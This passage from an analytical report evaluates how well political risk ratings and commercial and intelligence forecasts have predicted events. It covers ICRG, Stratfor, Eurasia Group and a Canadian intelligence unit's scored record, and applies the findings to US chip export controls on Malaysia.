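The estimate measures what lenders charge for political risk, and lenders can be wrong. In December 2009, 13 months before its revolution began, Egypt had the lowest spread of the 32 countries for which Bekaert and colleagues published figures. Lenders may also read the ratings, so any agreement between ratings and prices may partly reflect the ratings' influence.

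Share prices provide a harsher test, because a rating can predict them only if it contains something investors do not already know. *Political Risk, Economic Risk and Financial Risk* (Erb, Harvey and Viskanta, 1996) simulated an investor who bought shares in upgraded countries, sold shares in downgraded ones, and adjusted the portfolio every six months. Following ICRG's composite rating would have earned a risk-adjusted 10.7% a year, while following its political rating would have lost 0.8%. Investors seem to have already had the news by the time ICRG's editors changed a political score, though a rating can still be useful without beating the stock market.

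### The Arab Spring

Political risk ratings are meant to anticipate events like the uprisings of 2010 and 2011. Protests began in Tunisia on 17 December 2010 after Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire, and within two months the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt had lost power. Sottilotta checked how five organisations had rated the region beforehand. Three ranked countries from most to least risky.

| Ranking | Tunisia | Egypt | Countries ranked |
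|---|---|---|---|
| PRS Group, October 2010 | 93rd | 32nd | 140 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit, 2009–10 | 134th | 106th | 165 |
| SACE, Italy's export credit agency, 2008 | 109th | 62nd | 209 |

None of the countries about to go through dramatic political change appeared in any of the three top-fifteen lists. The other two organisations used broad categories. The OECD put Yemen in its highest-risk group, but Belgium's export credit agency gave Egypt, Tunisia and Syria the same war risk rating as New Zealand.

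PRS Group did best on Egypt, which it placed in the riskiest quarter of countries. Its score for Tunisia fell sharply between October 2010 and January 2011, by which time the protests had started, while its score for Egypt hardly moved. Sottilotta points out that none of the models allowed for unrest spreading from one country to its neighbours.

The Economist Intelligence Unit's index deserves the most criticism, because it was supposed to measure "the level of threat posed to governments by social protest" but rated Tunisia as more stable than France and Italy. One reason may be that it gave autocracies the same stability score as democracies, which would have made Tunisia look more stable. This change corrected The Economist's older model, which Howell and Chaddick had criticised for treating authoritarian rule as a source of instability, when such rule often keeps a country stable in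 the short term. Howell and Xie (1996), in *Asia at risk*, found that models with an underlying theory forecast better, but an error in that theory can affect every country's score.

Bekaert and colleagues suggest in defence that analysts may have correctly given the Arab Spring a small probability. No single episode can refute that, but the defence cannot be tested either, because a rank of 93rd does not correspond to any probability.

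A broader comparison gives the raters more credit. Gaillard (2020), in *Country Risk*, checked how well several generations of risk indicators had anticipated eight kinds of shock:

- international political violence
- domestic political violence
- expropriations
- high inflation
- deep depressions
- restrictions on capital flows
- sovereign debt crises
- exceptional natural disasters

The ratings of the magazine Euromoney and the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index did best. Countries in Euromoney's "risk-free" category and in the top quarter of the Forum's index were especially likely to avoid trouble. The Forum's index measures competitiveness, not political risk, so its success suggests that good ratings largely reflect the fact that rich, well-run countries have fewer crises.

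### PRS Group's own accuracy claims

The firm's marketing goes well beyond this evidence. PRS Group's *The Cost of Risk*, which promotes ICRG as the "gold standard" for 2026, includes four figures that sound like proof that ICRG can forecast events.

PRS Group says ICRG ratings typically start to deteriorate 44 months before a political risk insurance claim, but it doesn't name a study. The closest match is the OPIC test by Bekaert and colleagues, which used a 48-month window. They counted back from the event, not from the insurance claim, and found a decline whether they looked back one year or four. This fits a gradual decline better than a distinct warning at 44 months. The result is also an average across 20 countries that all had a loss, and the test didn't count how often ratings fell without a loss following.

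PRS Group also says that its ratings deteriorate 90 days before the mainstream media report major volatility, again without naming a study. The news test by Bekaert and colleagues used yearly data, so it could not support a claim about a 90-day lead.

The other two figures concern the cost of borrowing. One, which PRS Group attributes to Ajovalasit and colleagues (2025), links a ten-point drop in a country's rating with an average rise of 106 basis points in its sovereign spread. The other links a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the political rating with funding costs that are 1% lower per year. Both may well be true, and both are useful to a bond investor, but they describe how lenders treat countries with low ratings, not how often the ratings were right about political events.

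Such claims may become harder for outsiders to check because, according to PRS Group's *The ICRG Methodology*, only clients can now get the paper that explains the rating.

### Models that produce probabilities

PRS Group sells a second rating that comes closer to a forecast. William Coplin and Michael O'Leary, professors at Syracuse University, developed it over 20 years of research with American government agencies and large companies. Country specialists name the three regimes most likely to be in power in 18 months and in five years, and give each a probability. They then judge how each regime would change 17 factors, such as unrest, taxes on foreign companies and limits on foreign ownership.

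Each factor starts at its current level, from 0 (low risk) to 3 (very high). A regime can move it by between −1 ("less") and +2 ("much more"), and the model weights each move by the regime's probability:

factor score = current level + Σ (regime's probability × expected change)

Suppose restrictions on local operations in Malaysia are moderate, which counts as 1. The specialists give the present coalition a 55% chance and expect no change from it. They give a rival coalition 30% and expect slightly more restrictions (+0.5), and a weak minority government 15% and expect more restrictions (+1). The factor's score is then 1 + (0.55 × 0) + (0.30 × 0.5) + (0.15 × 1) = 1.30. For direct investment, the model averages seven such scores with equal weight, and an average of 1.30 corresponds to a grade of B−.

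The regime probabilities can be scored because each has a stated event and a deadline. Anyone with an archive of the reports could calculate their Brier score and compare it with that of a simple rule, such as always using incumbents' past survival rate as the forecast. Bekaert and colleagues collected the Coplin-O'Leary ratings by hand, but used the grades to explain bond spreads and did not score the probabilities. The grades correlated at about 0.75 with ICRG's political rating, so they probably share its strengths and weaknesses. PRS Group's claim that the system is the "most widely accepted" of its kind is about popularity rather than accuracy.

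Coplin and O'Leary also devised the Prince method for forecasting a single decision. The analyst lists the people and organisations that can influence the decision, then scores each from 1 to 5 on how firmly they support or oppose it, how much power they have, and how much priority they give it. Multiplying the three scores gives each actor's weight. The probability of the decision is the supporters' share of the total weight, with neutral actors' weight split evenly between supporters and opponents. Here is an invented example on whether BIS will drop the licence requirement for Malaysia.

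| Actor | Position | Firmness | Power | Priority | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president | For | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Nvidia | For | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Members of Congress who want strict controls | Against | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| BIS officials | Against | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

The supporters have 52 of 127 points, so the method gives a probability of 41%. If the president comes to badly want a deal with Malaysia, and his firmness and priority both rise to 5, his weight rises to 125 and the probability to 68%. The arithmetic is valuable because it makes the analyst's assumptions visible, but it cannot improve the guess about what the president wants, on which the answer mostly depends.

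The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who has sold forecasts through his own consulting firms, starts from similar inputs. His model places each player on a scale of possible outcomes, which might run from no licence requirement (0) to a complete ban (100). It weights the players by their influence and by how much they care about the issue, and its first estimate is the point with half the total weight on either side. It then simulates rounds of bargaining, in which players work out whom they can pressure and who will give way, until nobody gains by continuing. The predicted outcome may differ from what any player wanted at the start.

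Bueno de Mesquita's supporters often cite an accuracy of about 90%. The figure comes from the CIA's evaluation of an early version of his model in the 1980s. Stanley Feder, the CIA analyst who reported it, said the agency's conventional analysis was also right about 90% of the time, and thought the model's advantage was that its answers were more precise. If ordinary analysts were right equally often, the questions may have been fairly easy, and the 90% figure alone is weak evidence of the model's skill. A fairer test would also compare the model with a simple rule, such as predicting that the policy will stay the same. Sottilotta thinks models of this type can be very accurate in individual cases but are nearly impossible to use for rating many countries at once.

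### Why ratings miss chip controls

Political risk ratings grew out of the fear that a host government would seize a foreign company's property. Howell explains in *Evaluating Political Risk Forecasting Models* (2014) that the assessment works backwards from insurable losses to foreign investors. The tests likewise use OPIC claims and expropriations as their outcomes. The company in Johor faces a different danger, because Malaysia wants its data centre but the American government may block delivery of the chips.

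Current ratings of Malaysia illustrate the gap. Maplecroft's *Deep Dive* ranks it sixth-highest in the world for risk of a change of government. Continuum Economics' *Malaysia Country Risk Rating* rates overall risk "medium-low" despite growing tensions in the ruling alliance. Both ratings matter to an investor, since a new government could change electricity prices or land rules. But BIS imposed its licence requirement without any change of government in Kuala Lumpur, and a model that derives future risk from the next Malaysian regime would have provided no basis for predicting it.

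PRS Group's *Regional Political Risk Index (October 2020)* (2020) shows the United States scoring between 83 and 88 from 2016 to October 2020 on the index that combines all 17 Coplin-O'Leary factors, where 100 is safest. That score describes how safe it is to do business in America, so it doesn't measure the harm that American rules can do to a business in Malaysia. The same is true of the scores for the Netherlands, which controls exports of the machines that make advanced chips, and China, which controls exports of minerals that chipmakers need. A Johor data centre with American chips and Chinese customers depends on decisions by several governments, and no single country's rating combines them.

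Ratings also move too slowly to track AI policy. Erb and colleagues found that rating levels are very persistent, which makes sense for things that change slowly, such as courts or corruption. AI policy can change within months. The US government, for example, abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule about four months after issuing it.

A third mismatch is that chip controls fall on one industry, while a country rating covers them all. Sottilotta recalls an old distinction between "macro" risk, which affects all foreign companies in a country, and "micro" risk, which affects only some. A Malaysian hotel chain and a Malaysian data centre share the same ICRG rating, although the November rule threatens only the data centre.

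Clients can adapt PRS Group's system, because the Coplin-O'Leary worksheet has blank lines for their own factors and lets them weight each one. The company in Johor could add "American chip licences" and give it half the total weight. But it would then have to supply the current level, the probabilities and the expected changes itself, which is the forecast it wanted to buy. The Prince method and Bueno de Mesquita's model fit the problem better, because an analyst can apply them directly to a decision by BIS. However, their record on old CIA questions is weak evidence of how well they would forecast chip rules.

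## What happened when firms' published forecasts were scored

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) scored the prose forecasts in 14 documents. Nine were Stratfor's annual forecasts for particular countries, and three were reports by Jane's, a publisher best known for its reference works on the world's armed forces. The other two were declassified National Intelligence Estimates, which give the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies. The research organisation MITRE paid for the study, so neither firm was scoring its own forecasts.

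### From a sentence to a score

The inferred probability method has four steps, illustrated here with a sentence from the 2007 estimate on Iraq. The estimate stated that Syria continued to provide a safe haven for exiled Iraqi Baathists, members of Saddam Hussein's old party.

First, the researchers rewrote the sentence as an event: Syria will provide such a haven between January 2007 and June 2009. They kept each forecast's original wording even when it was vague, and added dates where a document gave none.

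Second, three readers studied the document and each wrote down a probability. The study's *Reader Instructions* told them to imagine working for a policymaker who insists on numbers, and to give the probability the authors seemed to have in mind rather than their own. They answered 90%, 95% and 70%, an average of 85%.

Third, two raters who had seen neither the document nor the readers' answers researched whether the event had happened. Both said yes. One rater's answer was enough if the other didn't know, but the researchers dropped an event if the two contradicted each other, as the raters did over a forecast that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish militant haven in northern Iraq. The readers had disagreed about that forecast too, answering 70%, 30% and 50%.

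Fourth, the researchers calculated the absolute error, which was 0.15 for the forecast about Syria and 0.83 for the same estimate's failed forecast about outside actors in Iraq.

The raters could determine whether 187 of the 237 events in the 14 documents had happened, and 115 had. The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 (1 would be perfect agreement), although one reader's answers averaged 71% and another's 62%.

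### Large errors, fairly good calibration

The mean absolute error was 0.356, which looks poor given that answering 50% every time would score 0.50. The documents also distinguished only weakly between events that happened, which had an average inferred probability of 74%, and events that did not, which averaged 52%.

Calibration was better. On average, the share of events that happened differed from the inferred probability by 0.11. The experts in Tetlock's earlier research, who gave numerical probabilities, were off by about 0.15. The table below groups the counts that Lehner and colleagues published for each probability level.

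| Inferred probability | Events | Happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 40–60% | 43 | 17 | 40% |
| 70% | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| 80% | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| 90% | 51 | 41 | 80% |
| 100% | 6 | 5 | 83% |

In these documents, events called "likely" happened more often than events called "unlikely". But events whose wording implied a 90% chance happened no more often than those whose wording implied 80%. There were only 51 events at the 90% level, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 89%. Since that whole range is below 90%, the documents were probably somewhat overconfident at that level.

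The same counts give a Brier score of about 0.20. Of the events, 61% happened, and a forecaster who had said 61% every time would have scored 0.24. The documents did about 17% better than this base rate, a modest advantage, though no forecaster could have known the base rate beforehand.

### A misprint in the worst result

Stratfor's 2011 forecast on Iran and Iraq scored worst of the 14 documents in the study. The study's results table lists its mean absolute error as 0.625, which is worse than answering 50% every time. According to the same table, the average inferred probability was 32% for the 20 events that happened and 50% for the eight that did not.

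This is almost certainly a mistake, because the study's overall averages can be reproduced only if eight events happened and 20 did not, which makes the error about 0.37. The counts for Stratfor's 2011 forecast on Sudan must also be swapped, which raises its error from 0.099, the lowest of the 14, to about 0.24. The events themselves support the corrections. Those for Iran and Iraq included American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, an Iranian blockade of the Strait of Hormuz and a wider war, none of which happened in 2011. Those for Sudan included the south's declaration of independence, which happened that July.

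With these corrections, Stratfor's mean absolute error over its 111 resolved events was about 0.35. Jane's had the same error on only 13 events, and the two intelligence estimates had an error of 0.37 on 63 events. The three sources forecast different things, so we can't use these errors to rank them.

The corrected figure still makes Stratfor's forecast for Iraq look better than it was. Stratfor wrote that the "core prediction" it had to make was whether the United States would withdraw its forces, and that it did not think a withdrawal likely in 2011. The last American troops left that December. The scoring gave this prediction no more weight than any minor one. Three of the 38 events on the readers' list for Iran and Iraq were about the same hypothetical American war against Iran: that it would happen, that it would take many months and that it would run huge risks. Because the war did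 not happen, giving it a low probability could earn three good scores.

The researchers had also meant to leave out conditional forecasts, but they included some with the conditions removed. Stratfor had written that Iraq would fall under Iranian domination if the United States withdrew. The readers had to give a probability that Iraq would fall under Iranian domination in 2011.

### How far to trust the readers and raters

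When both raters gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time. If each is right with probability r and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². That equals 0.79 when r is about 0.88, so each rater was wrong about one time in eight. Such random mistakes move every share in the calibration table towards 50%. When Lehner and colleagues corrected for them, the share at the 90% level rose from 80% to 84%, and the overall pattern barely changed.

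Hindsight could have distorted the readers' answers more seriously. In 2010 they read documents from 2006 and 2007, so they may have known what had happened and read more confidence into the forecasts that came true. To check, the researchers had them read Stratfor's 2011 forecasts in March 2011. If hindsight had improved the older forecasts' scores, the new ones should have scored worse. They scored slightly better, with a mean absolute error of 0.31 against 0.38 for Stratfor's older ones. But hindsight could have affected this check too, because one question was whether southern Sudan's independence referendum would pass in January or February, and by March the readers could have known that it had.

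Readers' own opinions seem to have some influence on the probabilities they infer from a report. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, later asked readers for their personal probabilities as well as inferred ones. If personal views had no influence, a reader who thought an event likelier than the report implied would be as likely to infer a below-average probability as an above-average one. But 61% of the inferred probabilities leaned the same way as the reader's own view. The effect is small by Stastny and Lehner's statistical measure, and it would matter most where the text is vaguest.

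### How the choice of what to publish changes the score

Lehner and colleagues argue that their error and discrimination figures are poor measures of the forecasters' skill, for two reasons. Analysts who write short reports on difficult subjects leave out forecasts that seem obvious, so they publish few probabilities near 0% or 100%. They also prefer writing about what will happen to writing about what won't. As a result, 114 of the 187 forecasts had inferred probabilities of about 70% to 90%.

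Even a perfect forecaster would get a large error from such a selection. Suppose a firm publishes only forecasts of 75%, and exactly 75% of the events happen. Three-quarters of its forecasts then have an error of 0.25 and the rest have an error of 0.75:

expected absolute error = 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

That is worse than the 0.356 in the study, even though the firm's calibration is perfect. With the spread of probabilities in the 14 documents, perfect calibration would give an error of about 0.32. So only about 0.04 of the 0.356 comes from bad calibration, and the rest comes from how uncertain the published forecasts were.

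Selective publication lowers measured discrimination even more. The firm that publishes only 75% forecasts has a measured discrimination of zero, but it might be very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. For example, it might privately forecast 100 events, giving 45 of them a 5% chance, 45 a 95% chance and ten a 75% chance. If it is perfectly calibrated, its expected error is about 0.12 across all 100 forecasts, but 0.375 across the ten it publishes.

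Lehner and colleagues think this problem doesn't affect calibration, because calibration compares each forecast only with others at the same probability level. They expect that adding the obvious forecasts would make the documents' calibration slightly better. Their argument works for selection by probability, but a firm can also pad its report with safe statements, and the documents contained some. Readers had to judge whether Sudan would be "a tense place" in 2011 and whether it would try to attract more business in 2006. The overall calibration figure cannot rule out that 25 of the 51 forecasts at the 90% level were safe bets that all came true. In that case, only 16 of the other 26 came true, or 62%, and those are the forecasts a client would pay for.

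The researchers say the solution is to ask every forecaster the same well-defined questions. Measures of error and discrimination then become meaningful, because no firm can choose its own questions. Stastny and Lehner did this with classified American intelligence reports, but no later study appears to have done it for a political risk firm or repeated the 2012 scoring on commercial forecasts.

This is a narrow base for judging the industry. Stratfor's nine documents cover Iran, Iraq, South Africa and Sudan in 2006, 2007 and 2011, and many of their events depend on one another. For instance, six of the 17 events on the readers' list for Iran in 2006 assume a settlement of the nuclear dispute. The sample includes nothing by Eurasia Group and nothing about export controls or chips, and every document is at least 15 years old. At best, the sample is evidence that a commercial firm's prose can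 contain real information about likelihood. Any claim that today's firms are as well calibrated on AI geopolitics would be a guess.

### Stratfor's report cards

Since then, most of the published scoring has come from the firms themselves. Stratfor has graded its annual forecasts since early in its history, and its founder continued the practice at his next firm (Friedman and Shapiro, 2016, *Forecasting 2016 final grades*). Harnagel explained that Stratfor's researchers go through the forecast line by line every December. A prediction that Beijing will cooperate more with Moscow on energy, military coordination and cyber technology counts as three assertions. The researchers mark each assertion as a hit, a miss or "wait and see", then give every section a letter grade from A+ to F.

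Stratfor keeps the analysts who wrote a forecast away from the grading, and the graders consider only the published words, not what the analysts meant. These are strengths, but the graders still work for the firm, and the procedure ignores how confident each forecast was. Harnagel reported that Stratfor ends each year with more hits than misses. That could mean barely more than half were hits, which would be disappointing if most of the forecasts had implied a 90% chance of being right.

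Stratfor's (2018) scorecard shows how hard it is to score forecasts that are worded vaguely. The firm had predicted that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran would "probably survive the year", and after the United States withdrew, it wrote that it had been wrong. But if "probably" meant 70%, three in ten such forecasts should fail, so one miss doesn't show that the firm misjudged the odds. Stratfor had also written that discontent with Brazil's political elite would be a "boon" for outsiders such as Jair Bolsonaro. It treated his election as confirmation, although it could have been right about the discontent helping him even if he had lost.

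In scoring its 2020 forecast, Stratfor (2020) admitted that it had not predicted Covid-19 but still called the forecast "strong", with "just a handful of misses". For Germany, it claimed to have been right about the result but wrong about the cause, because it had expected economic trouble without a pandemic. That is a weak hit, since preparing for American tariffs would not have made a client ready for a lockdown.

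The firm also credited itself with predicting that Mexico would curb northward migration. As evidence, it cited a fall in border crossings from 24 million in December 2019 to just under 8 million six months later. But numbers that large must consist mostly of ordinary travellers, and the US and Mexico had closed the border to non-essential travel in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

Stratfor's *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026) calls a "transparent record of our accuracy" essential, but only paying subscribers can now read the grades.

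### Ten verdicts on Eurasia Group

Eurasia Group leaves the annual review of *Top Risks* mostly to GZERO Media, which it owns. The review of the 2025 list gives a verdict on each of the ten risks but no grades, so the table tallies the verdicts under two rules. Under the lenient rule, a risk is a hit if the reviewer says its main claim came true, a partial hit if the reviewer accepts it only in part or calls it exaggerated or early, and a miss if the reviewer rejects it. The strict rule is the same, except that any reservation turns a hit into a partial hit.

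| Risk in 2025 | Verdict by GZERO Media | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lack of global leadership | An "easy call", though other governments' caution tempered the risk | Hit | Partial |
| 2. Trump's push for power | Right | Hit | Hit |
| 3. US-China breakdown | The "least accurate prediction" | Miss | Miss |
| 4. Trump's economic policies | Right about anxiety, wrong about the dollar, too gloomy about growth | Partial | Partial |
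| 5. Russian aggression | "Another easy call", though no ceasefire came | Hit | Partial |
| 6. Iran's weakness | "Dead on the money", though the regime had less trouble at home | Hit | Partial |
| 7. Global economic disruption | Less destructive than feared | Partial | Partial |
| 8. Unregulated AI | Hard to judge, perhaps "a bit early" | Partial | Partial |
| 9. Ungoverned spaces | Worse in some areas, better in others | Partial | Partial |
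| 10. Trouble for Mexico | A complex year, but the president managed Trump well | Partial | Partial |

The lenient rule gives four hits, five partial hits and one miss, while the strict rule gives one hit, eight partial hits and one miss. Both rules are defensible, so a firm could quadruple the hits it advertises by choosing the rule afterwards. The reviewer also called two of the four lenient hits easy. If they were, a client could have made those forecasts without Eurasia Group, so they show little about what the firm adds.

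Even the firm's own people judged the same year's forecasts differently. In GZERO Media's *Revisiting the top geopolitical risks of 2025* (2025), Bremmer counted Iran among the places where the list "fell short", because the country had remained stable internally. The other review called the Iran forecast one of the most accurate on the list.

The reviewers have disclosed their ties to the reports. GZERO Media's *Reviewing the Top Risks of 2020* states that Bremmer was its writer's boss and that the writer had worked on the reports for 16 years. The 2024 review carries a note that Willis Sparks had contributed to them for 20 years. It calls none of that year's ten risks a miss, and suggests that two of them, critical minerals and the pressure on companies from America's culture wars, might matter more later. Disclosure is welcome, but it doesn't make a reviewer independent, because someone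 who helped write a forecast may give it credit for what it was supposed to mean rather than what it said.

### A forecast that could fail

The reviews are most informative when the original forecast contained a number. In January 2023, Eurasia Group predicted that oil would rise above $100 a barrel by the end of the year. In *Hold us accountable*, Bremmer reported that the price had peaked just under $95 and called the forecast the list's "biggest miss". He blamed weak demand from China and a large increase in American oil production.

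Even on a generous reading, the event in this forecast did not happen. But the forecast gave no probability, so the size of the error is unknown. Its Brier score would be 0.36 if the authors meant 60% and 0.81 if they meant 90%. The top risk on the same list was that Russia would become the world's most dangerous rogue state. Bremmer's verdict on it began "Check and check," but the forecast set no threshold that would have required him to judge it wrong.

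Eurasia Group's clearest miss of 2023 was the forecast it had stated most precisely. This gives firms an incentive to be vague, since a firm could make its record look better by predicting an "energy crunch" without giving a price.

### What the lists left out

Harnagel wrote that Stratfor's misses are more often blind spots, meaning events the firm never considered, than failed predictions. Grading a forecast line by line doesn't count blind spots, so a firm's tally of hits and misses could leave out most of its failures. Stratfor does mention some omissions in its scorecards. For 2020, it listed Israel's new relations with Arab states, the fighting between India and China on their border and the growth of the insurgency in Mozambique.

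Covid-19 was both firms' largest omission that year. Eurasia Group published its 2020 list when almost nobody outside China had heard of the virus, then updated the report in March. GZERO Media's reviewer argued that the pandemic had mainly worsened risks already on the list, such as the conflict between the United States and China. This is partly true, but a pandemic worsens nearly every political risk, so the same argument could be made for almost any list of ten.

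The Iran war of 2026 is a harder case for Eurasia Group, because the firm had ranked Iran fifth on its list in 2023 and sixth in 2025, then left it out of the headings in 2026. War on the Rocks' *Global Risks Heating Up* (2026) reports that after the strikes of late February, the United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June. On 10 July Trump declared the ceasefire over, and the United States resumed its naval blockade and struck Iran daily. In early December, Tellyn's *What We're Watching* (2026) described clashes around the Strait of Hormuz as the most intense since the summer.

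Bremmer and Kupchan gave a war with Iran no heading of its own, but they may not have ruled one out. In their essay on the top risk, they expected the United States to use military power "more assertively, especially in the Western Hemisphere". A fair scorer might give them some credit for "more assertively". In the same passage they assumed that "external conflicts recede" during the year, which counts against them. Neither remark gives a probability for a war with Iran, so neither shows how surprised they should have been by one.

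Critics who count omissions have an unfair advantage, because they choose the events after seeing which ones happened. Suppose a forecaster knows in January the true probabilities of 200 possible crises that year. Ten have a 30% chance each, and the other 190 have a 2% chance each. If the forecaster lists the ten most likely, then on average three of the listed crises will happen, along with 3.8 of the unlisted ones. Even the best possible list of ten would therefore miss more crises than it caught, on average, and a critic could use those misses to make it look bad.

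Conversely, if nobody counts omissions, the firm can fill its list with safe entries and ignore everything difficult. Someone therefore has to choose the candidate events beforehand. In January, an outside panel could write down 50 possible events, each with resolution criteria, and ask the firm to pick the ten most likely. If eight of the 50 happened, a random list of ten would include 1.6 of them on average. A firm that picked five of the eight would have shown real judgement, while one that picked only one would have done no better than chance. If the firm also gave a probability for all 50, the panel could calculate its Brier score.

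A panel might still miss an event that nobody had imagined, but neither of these omissions was such an event. Pandemics had happened before, so a panel that began with past types of shock would have included one for 2020. After the 12-day war of 2025, any panel in January 2026 would have included the question of whether the United States would strike Iran again that year, and Eurasia Group would have had to answer with a number.

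## Intelligence analysis: its methods and measured accuracy

From 2005 to 2011, a Canadian government intelligence unit recorded numerical probabilities for most of its forecasts, so outside experts could later check them against events. No political risk firm is known to have done this. The unit's forecasts scored much better than the commercial ones that researchers have examined. Political risk firms hire former intelligence analysts, but the methods they have adopted from intelligence work are mostly rules for writing reports, not record-keeping.

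### Words with fixed meanings

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In their report, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favourable odds. The general who wrote the report was still troubled 16 years later that he had not insisted on figures, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018).

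Sherman Kent, a founder of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wanted to prevent such misunderstandings by giving each expression a fixed range of probabilities. On his scale, "almost certain" meant 87–99%, "probable" 63–87%, "chances about even" 40–60%, "probably not" 20–40%, and "almost certainly not" 2–12%. The scale had gaps, such as at 15%, and Kent did not test how readers understood the words. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main report series, according to a history published by the CIA.

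American intelligence agencies eventually chose to express uncertainty in words. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress required evaluators to check whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly, according to the National Intelligence University. A rule called Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set the current scale of terms in *Analytic Standards* (2015).

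| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Some reports give only the confidence level. Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgements of the 2017 American assessment of Russian election interference used none of the scale's expressions. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate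 confidence". A reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or only that the evidence was weaker.

Even if a firm used this scale, its forecast might be too imprecise for a client to make a decision. The company in Johor needs to know whether its chance is above 70%, but "likely" covers everything from 55 to 80%.

### Review and structured techniques

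Directive 203 also tells analysts to describe their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, assess alternative explanations, and make difficult judgements even at the risk of being wrong. Agencies must regularly evaluate their reports against these standards. The evaluators mostly grade how well analysts reasoned and wrote, and the directive doesn't require anyone to record whether forecasts came true. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (Van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the grading is reliable or valid.

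CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), a report on an ODNI-sponsored conference, describes several forms of review that other governments use. British boards of senior analysts give feedback on reports. Australia's intelligence office checks after a year whether its main judgements still hold, which is closer to measuring accuracy. The report also records a fear among American officials that the standards have become a box-ticking exercise.

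The best-known structured technique is analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. An analyst lists the plausible explanations and the evidence, then marks in a grid whether each item of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The technique is meant to stop people from settling on their first idea and looking only for evidence that supports it.

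Suppose an analyst is considering whether Washington imposed its licence rule on Malaysia to stop chips from being smuggled to China or to gain leverage in trade talks. The rule's exemption for users headquartered in the United States fits both explanations, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. An American offer to drop the rule in return for lower Malaysian tariffs (an invented example) would count against the smuggling explanation.

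The grid doesn't produce a probability. To get one, the analyst needs Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one explanation ÷ probability under the other)

If the two explanations start out equally likely, and the offer is four times as likely under the trade explanation as under the other, the probability of the trade explanation rises to 80%. If it started at 10%, it would rise to only about 31%. An analyst who just counts the evidence that fits an explanation badly ignores both the starting odds and the strength of each piece of evidence.

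Experiments give little support to the technique. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned to use it with colleagues who had not. Those who used it were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. The experiment was small and used an artificial problem, so the technique might still help with real ones. But a firm that advertises it has no good evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate.

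Better evidence supports brief training in judging uncertainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were strongly overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. The questions covered both present facts and future events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a given date. Civilians and soldiers were similarly overconfident, as were Americans and officials from other countries, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

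### The Canadian record

The Canadian unit's analysts had the opposite bias. They worked in the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior government officials. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored forecasts by 15 of these analysts. An analyst drafted each forecast and gave it one of nine probabilities, from 0 to 10 out of 10. A manager then reviewed the draft, and other experts and officials usually commented on it.

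The researchers started with 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. They left out 372 that used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too imprecise to express as a number, and 381 whose outcome was unclear. After two smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained. Two experts from outside the division determined the outcomes. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked.

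In 94% of cases the forecast was on the correct side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074, which splits into its three parts as follows:

0.240 (uncertainty) + 0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) = 0.074

The Canadian forecasts were about 69% better than the base rate alone, compared with about 17% for the 14 documents scored in 2012. The 2012 documents' miscalibration was 0.018, almost the same as that of the Canadian forecasts, so nearly all of the gap was in discrimination. Part of the gap may come from what each group chose to publish, since the Canadian reports contained many forecasts near 0 or 100% and the 2012 documents had few.

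Senior analysts were better than junior ones at discrimination, which means telling events that would happen from those that would not. Given one of each, senior analysts would have assigned the higher probability to the event that happened about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for junior analysts. The figures were 97% for forecasts that experts rated as easier and 91% for harder ones. Discrimination did not differ significantly between more and less important forecasts, or between those with deadlines under and over six months.

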